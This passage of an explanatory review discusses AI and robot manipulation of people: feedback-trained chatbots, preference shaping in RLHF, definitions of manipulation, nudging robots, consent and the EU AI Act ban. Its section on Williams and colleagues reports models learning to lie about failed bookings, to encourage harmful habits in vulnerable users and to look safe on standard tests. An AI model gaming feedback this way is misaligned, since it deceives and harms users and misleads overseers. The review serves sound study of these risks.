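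Researchers could run a fairly simple test by asking people what they want before they live with a robot, then offering them the same choices some weeks after it has gone. Randomly assigning people to a robot that tries to persuade them or one that doesn't would show whether the persuasion caused any change.

### Learning to manipulate people for approval

A system trained on people's approval can also raise its score by changing the approval they express, whether or not it changes what they want. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk with simulated users. A second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The best-rated sixteenth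 of conversations counted as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these labels, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

The conversations covered four kinds of use, with 28 subtypes and about 128,000 different openings. In one kind, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users described a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it, so the model learned to encourage the habit. It also learned to leave out the risks when users asked for advice about a harmful activity, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

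Not everyone with a drinking problem would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink, so the researchers made most of the users in those conversations independent-minded and only a few gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It identified the vulnerable users from background information about each user, even when that information didn't describe them as gullible.

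A made-up example shows why this is hard to notice. Suppose independent users rate good advice 8 and encouragement 1, while vulnerable users rate good advice 4 and encouragement 9. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone good advice gets an average rating of 7.92, and giving everyone encouragement gets 1.16. A model that gives each group what it rates highest gets 8.02. A company watching the average would see it rise by 0.1 and might think the model had improved slightly.

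Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Harmful behaviour remained common even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, yet the model scored better on the standard tests, so it would have looked safer than it was.

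The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it changed the form of the manipulation. The model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which kept users from finding out about the error.

The ratings in this experiment came from a language model that the researchers had told how to behave, and no real people took part. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show how often it happens in products. The researchers got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming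 questions.

Williams and colleagues call their finding "feedback gaming", and distinguish it from lasting changes to what people want. The model exploited ratings that were already a poor guide to users' interests. The researchers also tried training over longer conversations of up to ten exchanges, where slower forms of influence might work, but the training was too unstable for them to learn much. The experiment didn't include robots, but a household robot trained on its owner's approval would have the same incentive, and could hide a broken cup just as the chatbot hid a failed booking.

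### Teaching people to fit the model

Designers can also influence feedback on purpose, to make it easier for an algorithm to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) study this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. An algorithm that learns from people's choices relies on an assumption about how they choose. The usual assumption is that people compare two short clips of behaviour by **partial return**, the total reward within each clip. An alternative is **regret**, which measures how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best possible decisions.

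Their experiments used a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. In one clip, it makes three moves, collects two coins and ends up six moves away. In the other, it drives three moves straight towards the destination. The detour has the higher partial return, −1 compared with −3. But the best possible total for the whole trip is 43 after the detour and 45 after driving straight, so the direct route has lower regret. If someone chooses the direct route for this reason, an algorithm that assumes people choose by partial return may infer that they dislike coins.

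The researchers tried to bring people's choices into line with the algorithm in three ways:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. The 39 people who saw partial returns and the 43 who saw regrets fitted the matching model significantly better than a control group of 42 (p < 0.01 for both). This works only if the designer already knows the reward function, so it mainly shows that people can be influenced.
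- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group. This also worked for both (p < 0.01). When people then had to judge clips from a different game, it worked only for partial return. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.
- They changed only the question, with nine people in each group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return (p < 0.05). "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

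The tests compare individual answers, and each person gave dozens, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

The algorithm can then learn a better reward function from the same number of answers, and asking a new question takes almost no effort. In most of the experiments, the algorithm did learn better reward functions. The main exception was the group taught to use partial return in the original game. Their answers fitted the algorithm's assumption better than the control group's, but the algorithm learned worse reward functions from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to recover a unique reward function from partial returns.

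The researchers stress that they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the reward function behind them. Their experiments can't establish that this would hold outside a game, because they told everyone how many points each event was worth. Participants therefore had no preferences of their own about the vehicle that the training could have changed. Someone judging how a robot should move around their kitchen may form an opinion while answering, and training in what to pay attention to could easily shape it.

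The effects are also hard to control. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, but answers moved significantly towards regret instead. People's choices already fitted regret fairly well without any intervention, so designers could often change the algorithm's assumption instead of trying to influence people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue, however, that partial return is simpler to compute with, and that even a good model won't match people's choices perfectly.

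A more serious objection is that a designer may train people out of saying something important. Suppose one clip shows a robot arm swinging a knife past someone's hand without touching it, and another shows the arm moving slowly and dropping a spoon. A person asked about immediate outcomes might well choose the knife clip, because nothing went wrong in it, but would choose the slow one if asked about decision-making. An algorithm that received only answers about outcomes might never learn that the near miss was a problem. The researchers leave tests on physical robots to future work, but they suggest collecting answers to both kinds of question. In their example, judging by outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while judging by regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

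## When influencing a person is wrong, and what the law forbids

People who share a road or a task influence each other all the time. A robot car designed to avoid influencing other drivers could get stuck at the end of a slip road, and it would still affect the drivers behind it, who would have to brake.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that some would be useless if they didn't. A program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, for example, works only by changing what the student believes. They also describe stopping a system from pursuing influence by making it plan with a deliberately wrong model, in which its actions don't affect the person. Planners that treat people as moving obstacles already work like this. But banning all influence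 would rule out a lot of useful behaviour.

### Four tests for manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Carroll and colleagues don't define it themselves, but they identify four things a definition might depend on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to check is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to their effects, and from those effects to its reward. If a path from action to reward runs through the person's behaviour, the system has an incentive to influence them. For a merging car, the path runs from its steering to another driver's braking to the car's progress.

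A system with an incentive to influence people might not act on it, for instance because it had too little training. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if people can understand its behavior as a plan in which that effect serves its objective. This definition leaves open whether the system has a mind, and the designers remain responsible for what it does. One possible check, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, is to change how the world responds to the system's actions and see whether the system adapts. If a car stops cutting in once drivers no longer brake for it, it was probably cutting in because they braked. Other definitions of intent depend on what the system foresees, which is hard to establish for a robot like LILI that has no readable model of its partner.

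Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Someone who doesn't notice the influence can neither agree to it nor resist it. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Researchers can't measure covertness just by asking people whether they noticed the influence, because the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

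Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, in which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. To apply this definition, somebody has to decide what would have happened without the action, as with courteous planning and preference change.

### Three robots

The table applies the four tests to three robots described earlier.

| Test | Car that merges to make a driver brake | Robot that fails on purpose to lower trust | Drone that hides its aims |
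|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, braking opens a gap | Yes, the person takes over the glass | Yes, the person gives way |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | Low, the driver sees the car move over | High, the person has to believe the failure is real | High, the person must not learn that the drone always avoids collisions |
| Harm | Usually a few seconds' delay | None on average, in simulation | Probably a short delay |

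All three robots plan for a human reaction that raises their reward, so incentive and intent distinguish them from a robot that startles someone by accident, but not from one another.

The driver can see the merging car and guess that it is aiming for the gap, but doesn't know that it has calculated how hard they will brake. Carroll and colleagues don't specify which of these facts a person must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. If seeing the car is enough to make its influence overt, the merge isn't manipulation, but it may still be coercion. On one definition they cite, coercion leaves the target only one acceptable option. The merge fits that definition if the car pulls in so close that the driver must brake or crash, but not if it signals early and leaves the driver time to change lanes.

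The robot that drops bottles on purpose is the hardest to classify. Its method is plainly covert, yet in simulation the team lost fewer points than with a robot that tried to maximise trust, so dropping the bottles counts as manipulation only if manipulation doesn't have to be harmful. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. That definition wouldn't cover this robot, because the person knows and shares its objective of clearing the table without breaking the glass, and only the method is hidden. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, a web page about values in robot design, counts any influence that isn't fully transparent as manipulation, which would include the dropped bottles.

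The drone comes closest to meeting all four tests, although the harm is small. But it might still influence people who knew something about its method. People who read on a sign that the drone sometimes yields and sometimes holds its course still wouldn't know what it would do next. If they also read that it never hits anyone, they could ignore the drone. Disclosing anything about the table-clearing robot's method would end its influence, because a person who knew that it was dropping bottles on purpose would draw no conclusion about the glass.

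A definition of manipulation that requires all four conditions thus covers at most the drone, and one that leaves out harm also covers the dropped bottles. Carroll and colleagues report that some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation. That would include the merging car and even the robot arm that holds out a mug so that nobody has to twist their wrist.

Covertness seems to matter most in these cases, but it isn't always a reliable guide to manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls it a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire. For example, Borenstein and Arkin's *Robotic Nudges* describes Pleo, a toy dinosaur that cries out as if in pain when someone pushes it over. Its owner knows it is a machine and can hear exactly what it is doing, but may still find the cries hard to ignore.

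### Nudging people to behave better

Borenstein and Arkin of Georgia Tech ask whether designers may build companion robots that nudge their owners to treat other people better. A nudge, in the sense popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, changes behaviour without blocking any option or making it much more costly. For example, cash machines that return the card before the money make customers less likely to leave the card behind.

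A robot could smile when children share their toys and look disappointed when they don't. It could check its owner's calendar and suggest using a free hour to help with an adult literacy campaign. It could tap a parent on the shoulder when a child has been watching television alone for a long time.

The usual defence of nudges is that they help the person nudged, as the cash machine does. The tap on the shoulder is meant to help the child, and the parent may well take it as an accusation. Borenstein and Arkin say that nudging one person to help another goes beyond paternalism, which is already controversial. They set out two objections to nudging. The first concerns autonomy, since good motives may not justify interfering with a rational adult's choices. The second is practical, since companies and politicians can use the same techniques to sell things or win votes.

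The designer also has to decide what counts as better behaviour, which means choosing between moral theories that conflict, for example over whether it is right to lie for someone's benefit. Borenstein and Arkin use the example of John Rawls's theory of justice, which accepts social and economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, and the worst off in particular. A libertarian who bought a robot built on this theory would get advice based on principles they reject.

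They describe three ways to give the owner control, and don't choose between them:

- **Opt in:** the robot nudges only in ways that the owner has selected. This respects autonomy, but people tend to leave settings alone, so few owners might ever switch the nudges on.
- **Opt out:** the robot nudges until the owner stops it. More people would receive the nudges, for the same reason, but some may feel that the technology controls them.
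- **No way out:** the nudges have no off switch, much as some cars have a speed limiter. The argument for this is that the good of society sometimes outweighs the owner's freedom.

Letting owners opt in is the best answer to the objection from autonomy, because the robot then helps them become the people they want to be. It also partly answers the question of who picks the goal, but only owners get to choose. The children the robot rewards for sharing have no say, and neither do the parents of visiting children.

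### What a physical body adds

Researchers often argue that a robot's body gives it influence that a screen lacks, because people react automatically to things that move. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which infants followed a robot's gaze as they would a person's and adults attributed emotions to a moving stick.

The most useful evidence comes from experiments comparing robots in the room with agents on a screen. In experiments that Berzuk and colleagues cite, people were more likely to do what a robot asked when it was physically present, and they kept a greater distance from it. They felt more sympathy for a robot in distress than for a virtual character, and reacted more strongly to a robot in front of them than to a live video of one elsewhere. Franklin and Ashton add that people found physical robots more watchful and more enjoyable.

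Arnold and Scheutz's *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* discusses work by Li that helps explain these differences. Robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen, but people regarded on-screen robots and virtual characters much the same. Presence in the room therefore seems to matter, rather than body shape. Some of the effect may come from size, since a robot usually looks smaller on a monitor than in real life.

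Other striking results show that robots can pressure people, but not that a voice from a laptop would pressure them less. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue with a dull task, and nearly half did, although they knew they could quit at any time. In another, people poured orange juice over a plant on a robot's instructions.

Software without a body can also affect people strongly. In 2023, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika removed its ability to hold erotic conversations. Users were so upset that the company felt it had to post information about suicide prevention. The laboratory comparisons mostly measure short encounters, so they don't show whether a robot at home would influence someone more than a chatbot they talk to every night.

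A merging car's body matters for a simpler reason. Drivers brake because a collision could injure them, whatever they feel about the car.

### Can users give informed consent?

One way to make influence acceptable is to ask people first. Informed consent, a standard from medicine and research, requires that people receive the relevant information, understand it and then decide freely. Berzuk and colleagues argue that social robots make both understanding and free choice difficult.

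People understand a robot less well when its appearance doesn't match its abilities. For example, a robot may close its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. The philosopher John Danaher, whose work Berzuk and colleagues discuss, distinguishes robots that pretend to have an ability from robots that hide one. He considers hiding an ability worse, because people may become less careful and therefore vulnerable. The robot that drops bottles on purpose also hides an ability, but Danaher's reason hardly applies to it, since people who underestimate a robot become more careful.

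Knowing how a robot works doesn't necessarily stop people from reacting to it, so their choices may not be free. Viewers get attached to film characters they know are fictional, and owners may get attached to robots in the same way. A robot's design can also limit people's options directly. For instance, a robot that can hand over an object but can't take it back leaves the person holding it.

Berzuk and colleagues apply this to an earlier study in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. The researchers reported that he showed fewer autistic behaviours than in the classroom and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. If a company sold such a robot, parents would probably have to accept its contract as written, and might feel they had no choice because their child needed help. The child might tell the robot secrets without understanding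 that it could record them. Forbidding the robot to influence the child could not solve these problems, because the robot's purpose is to change the child's behaviour.

They recommend that designers reduce the mismatch between a robot's appearance and its abilities, or at least limit it to things that don't affect the decision to use the robot. Above all, a robot should not interfere with a person's decision about whether to interact with it. By this standard, a robot may encourage its owner to exercise but may not plead not to be switched off.

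The paper is an argument, not an experiment, so it can't show how often informed users fail to act on what they know. Its claim that social robots are "fundamentally deceptive" is also strong, given that it accepts that people don't simply mistake robots for living things. If a robot learns, nobody knows on the day of purchase how it will be influencing its owner six months later, so the company would have to ask for consent again.

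### People who never chose the robot

Consent is even harder to get from people who meet a robot that belongs to someone else. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a care robot works for the patient, the clinic or the relatives who bought it. In one of their scenarios, a household robot plays its manufacturer's jingle whenever it gives a child a high five. The parents may have agreed to this when they bought the robot, but the child did not agree to it and may come to like the brand without knowing why.

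Strangers have even less say. Berzuk and colleagues cite a study in which a robot asked passers-by for help. People helped it for nearly 30% longer when its script matched their cultural background. They could walk away, but they could not know that the robot had chosen its words for people like them.

A driver on a motorway can't walk away from a robot car that tries to influence them. People who use a road arguably accept what other drivers normally do, including merging in front of them. But that doesn't mean they accept methods human drivers don't use, such as predicting who will give way with data from a whole fleet of cars. Human drivers who cut in also know that others can do the same to them. Berzuk and colleagues point out that people expect this shared vulnerability from each other, and that robots don't have it.

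Berzuk and colleagues find a better starting point in tort law, which covers the duties people owe each other even without an agreement. In a classic British case, a woman became distressed after drinking a ginger beer that contained a decomposed snail. The court held that the manufacturer owed consumers reasonable care, whether or not they had a contract with it. Businesses that create a risk can have further duties. Bars, for example, profit from selling alcohol, so they have to take steps to keep drunk customers safe. They argue that companies whose robots lower people's guard should have similar duties.

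This approach suits other drivers better than consent does, because it limits what a robot car may do to them whether or not they have agreed. But it mainly deals with harm, so it would offer little protection to a driver who lost three seconds, or to a pedestrian misled by a drone that never came close to hitting anyone.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union has a specific ban. Article 5(1)(a), in the EU AI Act's *Chapter II*, forbids companies to sell or use an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

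1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

According to an explanatory recital in the EU AI Act, significant harm includes sufficiently serious effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators have to assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban and, according to Pingen (2025), can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's annual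 worldwide turnover.

The conditions overlap with the tests of intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, connects "purposefully" with the idea of intent as planning. On that reading, a company whose robot systematically manipulated people to reach its objective couldn't defend itself by saying it had never told the robot to do so. A court might read the word more narrowly, as referring to what the company's staff wanted.

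The ban can apply even when people are aware of the influence. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban treat subliminal techniques as covert by nature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. But the Act's recital on the ban also covers people who know about such a technique and can't resist it.

An ordinary merge would almost certainly not meet all the conditions. It makes another driver brake when they otherwise wouldn't have, which satisfies the third condition. But the car moves over in plain view, the driver can make an informed decision to let it in, and losing a few seconds isn't significant harm. A car that kept drivers guessing about whether it would avoid a crash would come closer to meeting them. Its maker could argue that drivers never know for certain what others will do. But the condition on harm would be much easier to meet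 if the bluffing made serious collisions likely.

The ban in Article 5 may not apply to the car's driving software. Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies only a few provisions to high-risk AI in products such as cars, which have their own safety legislation, and Article 5 isn't one of them.

The ban is more likely to matter for a household robot. Suppose a robot fakes distress whenever its lonely owner declines to buy an upgrade, and the owner gradually spends their savings on upgrades. The display is deceptive, the owner makes purchases they would otherwise have refused, and the financial harm is serious. A regulator would still have to show that the display appreciably impaired the owner's ability to decide, which could be difficult if the owner knew the distress was fake.

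The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also advise that companies should build in safeguards against manipulation they can reasonably foresee, such as safer design, transparency and user control. Scientists may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI, so a laboratory experiment with a robot that fails on purpose could go ahead. This research exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, for which the Act has special rules that require, among other things, participants' free and informed consent. A company testing a bluffing delivery robot on a busy pavement could hardly get that consent from everyone who walked past.

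A robot that the ban doesn't cover may still break other European laws. The Commission mentions consumer protection, product safety, data protection, and liability for any harm the robot causes. For a merging car, road traffic law and liability after a crash will probably matter far more than the ban on manipulation.

### Intent and proof outside the EU

Berzuk and colleagues, who write mainly about Canadian law, find that contract law is also poorly suited to robots. A valid contract requires both sides to understand what they are agreeing to. Courts presume that people dealing face to face can judge who the other is. A robot salesperson undermines this presumption because a customer standing in front of it can't see what data it is using to adjust its pitch.

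Other areas of law differ on whether manipulation has to be intentional. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulating a financial market is an offence in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom doesn't require intent. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require it either, but courts still treat it as important evidence. Few precedents address what intent means for an algorithm.

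Personalisation makes proof harder still. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have reacted, but a personalised advertisement may be aimed at one individual at one moment of the day. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who warns that companies may produce so many versions that they can't monitor them all or recover them later. A robot that adapts to its owner raises the same problem. Unless it keeps detailed records, nobody may be able to reconstruct what it did to influence its owner.

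Borenstein and Arkin reviewed the professional codes of the main engineering and computing societies and found them too general to guide many of a robot designer's decisions. None contained guidance on whether a robot may manipulate its user's behaviour, except perhaps where the user's safety was at risk.
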